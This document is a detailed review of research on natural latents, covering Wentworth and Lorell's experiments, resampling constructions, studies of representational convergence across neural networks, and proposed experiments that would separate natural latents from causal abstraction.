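Very few people have tried to test a natural latent directly, which requires choosing the observables and measuring how far a candidate latent falls short of mediation and redundancy. The only experiments with published figures for either condition used simulated systems in which every variable is normally distributed. There seem to be no published measurements of both conditions in a trained network, whether in a language model's activations or an image generator, or in the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnets that physicists use to study how large-scale order arises. Much of this research appears only in forum posts, so a small or recent test may have gone unnoticed.

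### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth set out to test the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021, more than two years before natural latents became his main tool. His starting idea, a forerunner of mediation, was that noise between distant parts of a system should destroy most of the information each part carries about the other, and that whatever survives should fit into a short summary. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his report on the first six months, divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have such summaries, that the summaries match the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learning system arrive at them.

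His first experiment tested the claim about short summaries on a simulated world of 50,000 variables. He laid the variables out on a plane and linked only near neighbours, so most pairs were many steps apart. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus noise. He then picked neighbourhoods of about 110 variables and computed a table of covariances between the variables in one neighbourhood and those in another. In a Gaussian system, the rank of this table (the number of linearly independent rows) is the number of summary variables needed to capture all the information the first neighbourhood gives about the second.

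The tables had more than 100 rows and columns, but Wentworth found a rank of at most 7 or 8. He thought the true rank was probably about 3 and the rest was numerical error. When he compared the same neighbourhood with two different distant ones, two of the three summary variables were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.996. The summary also had far fewer variables than the neighbourhood's boundary, and it stayed the same size as he enlarged the neighbourhood and the boundary grew. In random networks with no spatial layout, where every variable is a few steps from every other, the summary grew to 10 or 12 variables and often changed with the neighbourhood used for comparison.

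This is good evidence that simple spatial systems have short summaries, at least when all the links are linear. But a short summary establishes only mediation. Redundancy requires that we can recover the summary from either neighbourhood, which the experiment did not check. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.1 also need only a one-number summary, yet each is nearly useless for estimating the other. The size of a covariance depends on the units, so we can't tell from the published figures how many bits the neighbourhoods shared. The experiment also contained no learning system, so it has no bearing on the other two claims.

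Wentworth planned to move on to more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions, but this didn't work for chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until only conserved quantities, such as the total energy, remain predictable. Whether chaos destroys a piece of information depends on the whole path the system follows, so an approximation that holds only in a small region can't show what will survive. He went back to theory, though he believed he was close to a program that could take in a simulation and output its natural abstractions.

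### Attempts on image networks

In 2022 Wentworth tried to compute "local" natural abstractions in a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and reported that this worked quite well. He gave no figures, and the checks concerned information at a distance because he had not yet settled on the present definition of natural latents.

A more ambitious attempt followed in late 2023 and early 2024. According to *The Plan* (2024), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents found inside a standard image-generating network. If natural latents match human concepts, changing one should change one recognisable thing in the picture, such as the position of a person's head. Wentworth and Lorell took the easiest option at every step, hoping the editor would either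 work or fail in an instructive way. It did not work very well, they learned little from it, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

A reader asked how this fitted with the earlier success on digits. Wentworth replied that the two results were about equally good, but that on digits he had been content to "move any stuff in any natural way at all". That makes the 2022 result weaker than it first sounded. The editor's failure isn't strong evidence against the theory, because without published observables or error measurements we can't tell whether the network had no suitable latents, the shortcuts missed them, or the editing step damaged the picture.

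Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, where natural latents might supply the summary variables a simulator needs at each scale, but got no notable result. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator. A year later, Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) reported no result from it.

They chose images over text because Wentworth wants to learn about patterns in the physical world, and he argues that pixels relate to that world more simply than words do, since words are already high-level descriptions. Several readers disagreed, and one argued that text is cleaner and maps more naturally onto concepts people understand. The choice also makes the two accounts harder to compare. Nearly all the tests of causal abstraction on large networks use language models, so even a successful image editor would not have been tested on the same networks.

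### Building a latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell have a general procedure for constructing a candidate latent when nobody has one in mind. It redraws every observable at random, given the values of all the others, and uses the full set of new values as the latent. In symbols, the new latent X′ has the distribution

P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | all the other observables).

Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of one biased die. To redraw the first batch, we estimate the bias from the other two batches, pick a bias at random from the plausible range, and generate 500 new rolls with it. We then do the same for the second and third batches. The individual rolls have changed, but the frequencies of the six faces are nearly the same, because each new batch comes from nearly the same bias. The 1,500 new rolls therefore carry information about the bias and almost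 nothing else about the original rolls.

Wentworth and Lorell checked the procedure numerically on 24 noisy measurements of one quantity. The quantity follows a standard bell curve, and the noise in each measurement has half its spread. They compared the resampled latent with the true quantity:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, one measurement (bits) | Redundancy error, all but one (bits) |
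|---|---|---|---|
| True quantity | 0.000 | 2.139 | 0.030 |
| Resampled measurements | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.030 |

The middle column shows how much information about the latent is still missing when only one measurement is known. The last column shows the same quantity when 23 of the 24 measurements are known, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

The resampled latent matches the true quantity almost exactly, so the construction worked. However, neither the resampled latent nor the true quantity is a good natural latent over single measurements, because one measurement gives only about 1.2 of the roughly 3.3 bits of information that all 24 together give about the true quantity. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 would reduce the redundancy error to about 0.49 bits.

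The procedure's distinctive advantage is that it can show that no good natural latent exists. With three or more observables, if some latent has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red, the resampled latent's redundancy error is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. (This result is separate from the later resampling theorem that proved false.) In the example, the bound rules out any latent for which 9ε_med + 7ε_red is below 2.13 bits. A latent with perfect mediation would therefore need a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. The true quantity's error is seven times that, so the theorem leaves open a wide range of possible errors.

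For photographs, the main difficulty is the redrawing, which requires sampling one part of a scene given the rest. Wentworth says he still can't solve a closely related problem, sampling the fine detail of a small region given a high-level summary. A network that fills in missing parts of pictures could do the redrawing approximately, but its mistakes would become part of the latent.

### Checking a signal found by another method

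When a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Wentworth gave a different procedure. He expects that researchers will typically find some internal signal by any available method, then check whether it satisfies the two conditions over some choice of variables. He added that resampling, which he had previously thought of as the central method, is useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for instance when designing a toy environment with known natural latents for training a network.

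This makes methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) and sparse autoencoders possible sources of candidates. Suppose one of them finds a direction in an image network that tracks the colour of a bicycle. A check might run as follows:

1. Choose the observables, for example the left and right halves of each photograph.
2. Train one predictor to estimate the signal from the left half alone and another to estimate it from the right half alone. The uncertainty that remains is the redundancy error.
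3. Among photographs with the same value of the signal, test whether the left half still helps to predict the right half. Any help is mediation error.

If the bicycle extends across both halves of the image, its colour should do well on redundancy. It will do very badly on mediation, because the halves also share the weather, the street and the camera quality. Almost any single concept will fail on mediation for two halves of a rich scene, as the continent does for two articles about a city.

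One remedy is to choose observables that suit the concept. Wentworth describes looking for a large summary of a whole system, then for components of that summary that are natural over smaller pieces of the system. In an electronic circuit, this could pick out separate wires and transistors. For the bicycle, the observables might be patches of its frame, though the patches also share the lighting, which the latent would have to include. But choosing the observables gives researchers much the same freedom as a flexible alignment map. If they try enough ways of dividing the data, they may find one over which a favoured signal looks natural, so they should fix the division before the test or check it on fresh data.

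Researchers also haven't settled what kind of check to run. The same reader asked whether they would test samples for independence or derive the conditions from the network's internal structure, which would protect better against unusual inputs. Wentworth called this a big open question.

### Obstacles to measuring the two conditions

Both conditions concern probabilities over very large objects. Half of an MNIST image has 392 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10¹¹⁸ possible halves, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. Wentworth ran into the same problem in 2021. Exactly computing which information survives at a distance requires adding up the effects of every combination of noise in between, and no efficient general method is known. Even storing the answer explicitly takes space that grows exponentially with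 the number of variables.

Researchers would have to use trained predictors instead. A weak predictor overstates the redundancy error if it can't work out the latent from one half of a picture, and understates the mediation error if it misses a subtle link between the halves. A low measured redundancy error on fresh data is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a low measured mediation error might only reflect a poor predictor. To make the mediation result reliable, a study would need to show that its predictor can detect dependence of a known size.

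A separate problem is that redundancy depends on which variables are chosen as observables. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out that no single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could equally belong to a cat. Only much larger pieces of the dog carry that information redundantly. *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, raises this dependence as a weakness of the theory.

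Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division into variables because causes act locally, so it would make no sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. The reviewers were not convinced. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This description is sensible, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Locality probably rules out most of the absurd ways to divide a photograph. It is less useful for a text, where a pronoun may depend on a name several pages earlier, and even less useful for a network's activations.

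The number of observables also matters. Dividing the data into many small parts makes each part less informative, as with the 24 measurements, and weakens the guarantees in the theorems. A few large parts make redundancy easier to satisfy, but each part has more dimensions, so the entropies are harder to estimate. A test on two large halves also can't show that the information is present throughout the data.

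A latent in the data need not be a latent in the network. Wentworth and Lorell define latents within a generative model of an environment, so a researcher studying an image generator has to choose between the distributions of the photographs it trained on, the pictures it generates and the activations inside it. These distributions differ. If the generator puts a blue sky in every picture, for example, the colour of the sky carries no information in its output, even if it is part of a natural latent in the photographs. Conversely, two groups of units may share information only because the same earlier layer feeds both, and that redundancy might correspond to nothing in the world.

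### The dispute over missing experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that nobody had run a major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, since he had developed the theory to run such tests. They were unsure whether his programme was much closer to one than it had been in 2021. Ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts.

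Wentworth agreed with part of this. He said he had been overexcited about one theoretical claim and that finite systems were harder to handle than he had expected. But he defended the shortage of experiments, saying that he runs them when he can learn something about the right answer, and that he had not yet worked out the details that determine whether an experiment measures the right thing. He said he was trying to find the truth quickly rather than assemble a proof that would convince sceptics.

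The reviewers accepted that academics often spend too much effort making their work defensible. They still thought more precision would help him reach true results sooner, and they warned about people who think constantly about important problems without producing anything concrete that others can use.

Wentworth's defence was reasonable in early 2023, when the theory handled approximation badly and an imperfect result would have been hard to interpret. It is weaker now because natural latents come with errors in bits for both conditions, so a researcher can say exactly what to measure, even if measuring it is difficult. Lack of people is probably part of the explanation. The entry *Natural Abstractions* in the Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research separate from the 2023 review, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time, and lists mostly theoretical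 outputs.

A reader of the 2025 update made the harsher criticism that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a habit Francis Bacon faulted in the followers of Aristotle. He would have started by studying particular words in detail. He also thought that natural latents lump together different things, such as one particular tree and the category of trees.

The theory distinguishes a single tree from the category of trees by their observables. The observables for a single tree might be its parts or its appearance at different times, while those for the category would be separate samples of trees. Measurements could show whether the same conditions describe both cases well, but nobody has published any.

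### Whether the conditions select the variables that matter

Some readers doubt that mediation and redundancy are the right conditions. One saw the point of natural latents for physical quantities like heat but not for man-made categories like cakes, and thought the analogy between the two didn't rest on any important property of reality.

Another reader defended the conditions with the example of parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. In a row of magnets that each point up or down at random, the parity of the number pointing up is a precise fact about the whole row, but it's useless for most purposes, and the conditions reject it. Once we know the parity, any magnet can be worked out from the others, so mediation fails. If one magnet is hidden, the parity is as uncertain as a coin toss, so redundancy fails. Energy and temperature, in contrast, behave like averages, so hiding one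 magnet hardly affects our estimate of them.

The conditions exclude that piece of trivia, but they don't exclude all trivia. If every photograph in a collection had the photographer's name printed in each corner, the name could be recovered from either half of a photograph, so any natural latent between the halves would have to include it. The conditions can also exclude important information, such as a crack in a single bolt of a bridge, which may matter a great deal even if nothing else in the bridge shows any sign of it.

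Wentworth's account of gases suggests a reply. After a short time, chaos has destroyed all information about a gas except its energy, volume and number of particles, so no observer, however intelligent, can use anything else to predict its motion. In general, he argues, information that travels over a significant time or distance must leave traces in many places. On this view, the crack would become part of a natural latent once the bridge began to sag, but an engineer needs to know about it earlier. The reply explains why natural latents help predict distant events, but people also care about local ones. The reader who cited Bacon also suggested that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI system might not find them natural.

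Wentworth still calls natural latents a major foothold and says they are arguably the only rigorous one so far. They specify which information a high-level description should contain, but not how to represent it or what laws relate the variables, and his main work has moved to those open questions. He plans to keep getting feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems. This can expose a definition that gives absurd results for a gas or a circuit, but the person checking already knows which variables the definition should produce.

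He also describes a second approach, which is to train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, work out what each one represents, and check whether the representations converge. He considers this area much less understood than the mathematics of physical systems, because nobody knows in general how a network represents a pattern in the data.

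## Indirect evidence: similar representations across different models

Nobody has published measurements of mediation and redundancy in a trained network, so the empirical case for natural latents relies on signs that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite four such signs. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out its possible meanings before they hear it. Neural networks seem to contain features that people can interpret. Engineers can merge language models and get a working model. And different networks seem to represent their inputs in similar ways.

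Wentworth and Lorell use these observations to show that there is something to explain, so the observations support their theory only if it explains them better than the alternatives do. Each of the first three has an obvious alternative explanation. Babies could share concepts with the adults who use the words because they have the same senses and kind of brain. Networks that learn from human writing could get human concepts from the writing. The source cited for merging is a blog post about combining fine-tuned language models, which usually start as copies of one network and could be similar for that reason.

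The fourth observation has prompted much more research, including several attempts in 2026 to correct or limit it.

### How researchers compare two networks

Researchers compare two networks' representations by comparing how each network relates inputs to one another. If the activations for "dog" are closer to those for "wolf" than to those for "jellyfish" in both networks, the networks share that relation, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. Researchers can't compare the activations number by number, because the two lists of activations may differ in length and the first entry in one doesn't correspond to the first entry in the other.

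The most common measure in this debate is mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mutual kNN. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers take a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the *k* other pictures with the most similar activations in the image network. For its caption, they find the *k* other captions with the most similar activations in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that match:

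mutual kNN = average of (number of matching neighbours ÷ *k*).

If *k* is 10 and two of the ten neighbours match on average, the score is 0.2. With 1,024 captioned pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Other measures use all pairs of inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the pairs by distance in each network and checks whether the two rankings match. The centered kernel alignment (CKA) score depends most on the directions in which the activations vary most.

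### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Pictures and texts are both projections of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should represent similar relations between things. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects.

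Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main experiment. Huh gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and 11 language models, and found that their representations grew steadily more similar as the models became more capable. Comparing pictures with text was important because networks trained on the same data might have similar representations simply because they learned its quirks.

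Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because few representations work well for many tasks at once. They also show that, in a simplified world, certain learners would represent two events as more similar the more often they occur together relative to chance. The representation would then reflect the world rather than the type of data. This resembles the motivation for natural latents, but the result concerns how often pairs of events occur together and doesn't identify a variable that makes the parts of the data independent.

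The similarity in the original experiment was also low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.135 for one image network and one language model on the same 1,024 pairs. This score is well above chance, but it means that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched.

### Corrections for network size and sparse data

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, measures such as CKA give even unrelated activations a score above zero, and that score is higher when the activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score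 rises by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times to find out what scores arise without any real relationship. They set the zero point near the 95th percentile of these scores and rescale the raw scores so that 1 stays at 1. If the zero point is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

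They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

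Koepke and colleagues doubt that the neighbours in these tests are close. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten most similar to a photograph of a car may include vehicles of any kind, since nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the image network can find another car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make, so their neighbours no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

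The score fell as the dataset grew. With ten neighbours, it went from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With a single neighbour, it went from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of networks trained on the same type of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall. A score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, but identical representations would agree no matter how dense the data were.

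Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the items, however large the dataset, and the score between pictures and text stayed stable. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, so the agreement concerns broad categories. They also tried longer captions, in case the short ones had left out too much. Agreement improved as captions grew to about 100–250 words, then levelled off. Measured by RSA, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

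### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend continued. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the 2024 study did not become more similar to vision models at the rate that trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace some of this disagreement to the captions. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model on several datasets. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's similarity to the vision model and its performance on a general knowledge test was 0.46. The correlation was 0.66 with careful human descriptions, and still 0.59 after they shortened these to a tenth of their length. Similarity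 did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical problems.

This restores the trend for newer models but does not answer the objection about sparse data, because Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs. They also report that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, while two models of the same type scored about 0.5.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies reach different conclusions because they use criteria of different strictness. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. It adds that two networks may match on one set of inputs and differ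 on another.

### Other reasons for networks to agree

Natural latents would explain some agreement between networks, but so would more ordinary causes. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between vision and language models "expected from overlapping internet data". Networks with different training sets may have learned from many of the same websites. Even when one network is trained only on pictures and the other only on text, people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and those choices could make the networks agree.

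The captions are a more specific problem because each was written to describe its picture, so it tends to mention what people notice. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and texts in the original experiment contained very similar information by design. Agreement between models on such a dataset may reflect the concepts of the people who built it.

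Architecture and training methods are a third possible cause. Huh and colleagues observe that the designs and objectives of image and text models have become very similar. The training objective can matter more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters was more similar to vision models than a language model with 72 billion parameters was (0.184 against 0.154). The small model was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict representations instead of the next word. It was also trained on texts that accompany images on the web, which may explain part of its lead.

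These causes don't exclude natural latents. Two networks trained on the same data might both represent a natural latent in that data. But the similarity scores would look much the same if the networks shared something else, and none of these studies measures mediation or redundancy. To separate the explanations, a study would first need to find agreement that persists when the data, design and human descriptions differ.

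The low agreement on fine details isn't strong evidence against natural latents either. Suppose the observables are a picture of a car and a caption that doesn't mention the car's pose. The pose fails the redundancy condition, so a natural latent would contain only information present in both, such as the fact that there is a car. The theory is therefore compatible with agreement on broad categories and disagreement on details, but so are the rival explanations.

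### Similar geometry and translatable variables

The translation theorem is about whether one agent's variable is a function of another's, which can be true even when their representations are not similar. Suppose one network arranges the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and another arranges them in alphabetical order. Monday's neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday in the first network and Friday and Saturday in the second. The neighbour overlap for Monday is zero, but each network's variable can be computed exactly from the other's.

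Two networks can also have nearly identical geometry even when one lacks a variable that the other has. For example, if a network uses one small activation to record whether a sentence is negated, deleting that activation would hardly change which sentences are neighbours, but nobody could recover the negation from the remaining activations.

Herbst and colleagues kept only the directions in which activations varied most, discarding 60% of the variance in both networks. For most models, mutual kNN stayed the same or rose slightly. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. A high mutual kNN score therefore gives little evidence about variables outside those 100 or so dimensions.

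They also found that separately trained models can score higher on neighbour overlap than CLIP, a model trained specifically to give a picture and its caption matching representations. So higher neighbour overlap doesn't always mean that it's easier to match an item in one representation to its counterpart in the other.

Direct attempts to translate between models' representations are more relevant. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 researchers found a way to translate one language model's representations of sentences into another's. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. It attributes this to the data itself and predicts that the mismatch will persist however large the models become. Other researchers have trained simple maps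 between vision and language models that work well enough for some tasks, so translation may be useful even if it is incomplete.

When two language models read the same text, some function is almost guaranteed to translate one model's activations into the other's. Even transformers with random weights almost surely give each input different activations, so one model's full activations determine the text, and therefore every variable in the other model. An informative result would have to show that a particular variable in one model is a simple function of a particular variable in the other.

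### Belief states in a pretrained language model

Research on belief states starts with a specific latent variable rather than a whole representation. A belief state is a running estimate of the probability of each value of a hidden variable. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. They found that the networks' activations encoded the correct probabilities of the hidden states.

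The possible probability distributions over three states form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents all three being equally likely. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features whose directions lay in a common small subspace, then fitted a triangle or a shape with more corners to each group's activity. Thirteen groups passed the screening for promising candidates, as did three groups that Levinson formed at random as a control.

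A triangle can appear even when the network tracks no probabilities, because three features might each respond to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the network's next-word probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners or in the interior, and two passed for both. None of the three random groups passed, according to the paper's text and the rows of its results table, but the table's caption says one did.

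Five of the 13 non-random groups succeeded, and none of the three random control groups did. Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but three controls are too few to make it convincing. If the five successes had been distributed at random among all 16 groups, none would have been in the control groups about 29% of the time. The control groups also contained 17 to 51 features each, compared with 4 to 26 in the other groups.

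Only one group also responded well to steering. Its corners seemed to represent text in the first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, a second language model judged that the new text matched that corner 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best random group. This group passed the prediction test only near its corners and failed in the interior, where a real mixture of probabilities should matter most. Levinson treats the findings as preliminary because nobody knows the true value of a variable like grammatical person at every point in ordinary text.

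### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) solved that problem by adding a known variable. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, while Jerpelea steered it slightly at every token along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction was the hidden variable, and its eight possible values formed a ring. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its value and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it stayed at each value for about 20 tokens on average.

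Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents, without giving it the variable. One control network learned from text written without steering. A second learned from text steered with the same eight directions, but the variable could jump to any of the other seven values instead of only to neighbouring ones.

An ideal observer who knew the steering rules and the writing model's probabilities could name the current value 76% of the time. A linear readout from the trained network's activations was right 58% of the time and explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities. For the control with jumps to any value, the figures were 52% and 41%.

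Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the active direction, which doesn't require knowing the ring. The remaining difference seems to come from the order of the values. When Jerpelea looked only at text before the variable's first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help, the two networks performed equally well.

The network also represented the eight values themselves in a ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each value, again using only text before the first change, because traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour, could otherwise have produced a ring. The best-fitting circle explained 38% of the differences between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight values on a ring, the true order fitted best. In both controls, the true order ranked near the middle.

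This is good evidence that a network can learn the structure of a hidden variable from realistic text. But Jerpelea did not intervene on the network, so we don't know whether it uses the ring to predict words. The study also covers only one pattern of changes, one set of directions and one writing model.

### Whether the planted variable could be a natural latent

Jerpelea does not discuss natural latents, but the design gives enough detail for a rough check, using the two halves of a document as the observables. The variable changes too often to be redundant over long passages. The midpoints of the halves are 128 tokens apart, and the variable has the same value at both about 16% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Knowing its value at one midpoint provides only about 0.03 of the 3 bits needed to specify which of the eight values it has at the other.

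The value at the boundary between the halves is a better candidate, since text on both sides carries information about it. But each token supplies only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence, or 1.4 to 2.9 bits over 20 tokens, so the variable tends to change at about the time the text has revealed it. An observer who is right 76% of the time still lacks about 0.5 to 1.5 bits of information about the value, so redundancy would hold only loosely.

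Mediation fails more clearly. Given the hidden variable's value at the boundary, its earlier values add no information about its later ones. But the words in the two halves are still related, because the writing model chose each token after reading all the text before it. If the first half of a document is about a computer game, the second half probably is too. A natural latent would have to include the topic, the names, the style and everything else the halves share.

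The ring itself is a better candidate for redundancy if the observables are two large collections of documents. Someone who didn't know the order of the values could learn it from either collection, much as either half of the die rolls reveals the die's bias. The order alone still couldn't mediate between the collections, because both also reflect the grammar, facts and tendencies of the model that wrote them.

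## Experiments that would tell the two frameworks apart

No published experiment seems to have taken one variable and measured both how close it comes to being a natural latent and whether trained networks compute with it. Designing one requires first working out where the two frameworks' predictions could conflict. Their definitions cannot conflict, because causal abstraction relates an algorithm to a network, while the definition of a natural latent relates a variable to a probability distribution. A variable can therefore meet both standards, one or neither.

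The two frameworks can be tested against each other only through their predictions. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as Wentworth and Lorell motivate it, predicts that networks will tend to share the natural latents in their data. Researchers who use causal abstraction usually expect a network to learn the variables its task requires, and expect IIA to detect them. An experiment can therefore test whether a variable's naturalness in the data or its usefulness for the task better predicts whether networks contain, share and use it.

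### Four combinations of natural and used

| | The network uses it for its answer | The network does not use it for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural latent** | The bias of a die, when predicting the next roll | The format of a worksheet, when answering one of its sums |
| **Not a natural latent** | The carry between two random digits, when adding them | Whether the first digit is prime, when adding them |

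Finding the die's bias in a network would fit both frameworks, and neither predicts that an adding network will keep track of primes, so these cases can't tell the frameworks apart. The carry and the worksheet format are more informative because each has only one of the two properties. The carry is used to compute the sum but isn't a natural latent of the data. The worksheet format is a natural latent, but the sum doesn't depend on it.

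### The carry between two random digits

Let the observables be two ones digits, A and B, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The carry C is 1 if they add up to ten or more. If A is 7, then B must be at least 3, which is true of seven of the ten digits. In general, a first digit of *a* leads to a carry for *a* of the ten possible second digits, so 45 of the 100 pairs have a carry. The entropy of the carry is

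H(C) = −0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.99 bits.

The redundancy error depends on how much each digit reveals. A first digit of 0 leaves no uncertainty about the carry, but a 5 leaves a full bit, and a 1 or a 9 leaves 0.47 bits. Averaging over all ten digits gives

H(C | A) = (0 + 2 × 0.469 + 2 × 0.722 + 2 × 0.881 + 2 × 0.971 + 1) / 10 ≈ 0.71 bits.

One digit therefore removes only 0.28 of the 0.99 bits, and redundancy fails badly.

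Mediation fails too. Because the digits start out independent and the carry is a function of them, the information they share given the carry is

I(A; B | C) = H(C | A) + H(C | B) − H(C) ≈ 2 × 0.7086 − 0.9928 ≈ 0.42 bits.

A constant has zero error on both conditions, which is better than the carry, because the digits share no information for a latent to explain. The translation theorem doesn't help here either. Even if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the bound on Alice's carry is 2 × 0.71 = 1.42 bits, which is more than the carry's entropy.

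A mechanical adding machine depends on the carry. When the ones wheel passes nine, a lever pushes the tens wheel forward one step.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's introductory essay raised the general problem by asking how the theory handles synergistic information, which appears only when several parts are combined. Each digit alone supplies 0.28 bits about the carry, and the other 0.42 bits appear only when both digits are known. Much of what a network computes must be synergistic, because the purpose of most computation is to combine separate pieces of input.

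### Observables that make the carry natural

We can split the finished sum 17 + 25 = 42 by column into two observables. One is the pair of ones digits, 7 and 5. The other is the tens column with its result, 1, 2 and 4. Either one determines the carry, since 7 + 5 is at least ten and 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. If all the digits are random, the columns share no other information, so both errors are zero and the carry is an exact natural latent.

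The adding machine has not changed, so the claim that the carry is a natural latent is incomplete until someone names the observables. Mueller and colleagues' failure to find a carry in language models is therefore not evidence for or against natural latents.

If researchers may choose any observables they like, the claim can't be false, because every variable that can be computed from the data is an exact natural latent over some pair of observables. One observable can be the variable's value, and the other can be all of the data. Each observable then determines the variable. Once the variable is known, the first observable has only one possible value, so the two are independent. This result resembles the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, with the choice of observables in place of the choice of alignment map.

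Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the observables as separate in time or space, although their mathematics doesn't require it. Requiring that separation would exclude the trick, since the value of the carry isn't a place in the sum. It wouldn't help us choose between the two ones digits and the two columns, which are all places on the page. If we instead divide the data into the network's input and its correct output, then for any task with one right answer the natural latent is that answer and never an intermediate step. Between "17 + 25" and "42", for example, it is 42. Researchers need to fix the observables in advance and to have a reason for their choice that doesn't depend on the result.

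### A worksheet format that the answer ignores

Suppose a worksheet has 20 random sums, written either all in numerals ("17 + 25") or all in words ("seventeen plus twenty-five"), depending on a coin toss. The observables are the first ten sums and the last ten. Any one sum shows the format, and the two halves are otherwise unrelated, so the format is an exact one-bit natural latent.

A network that has read the sheet must give the answer to the seventh sum, always in numerals. The correct answer doesn't depend on the format, so the high-level model predicts that swapping the format won't change it. A feature with no effect on any output would also pass this test, so researchers need a second output that does depend on the format, such as the next line of the sheet. If one swap turns the next sum from numerals into words and leaves the answer at 42, the network represents the format and uses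 it to continue the sheet but not to add, so the format is unused only for the answer.

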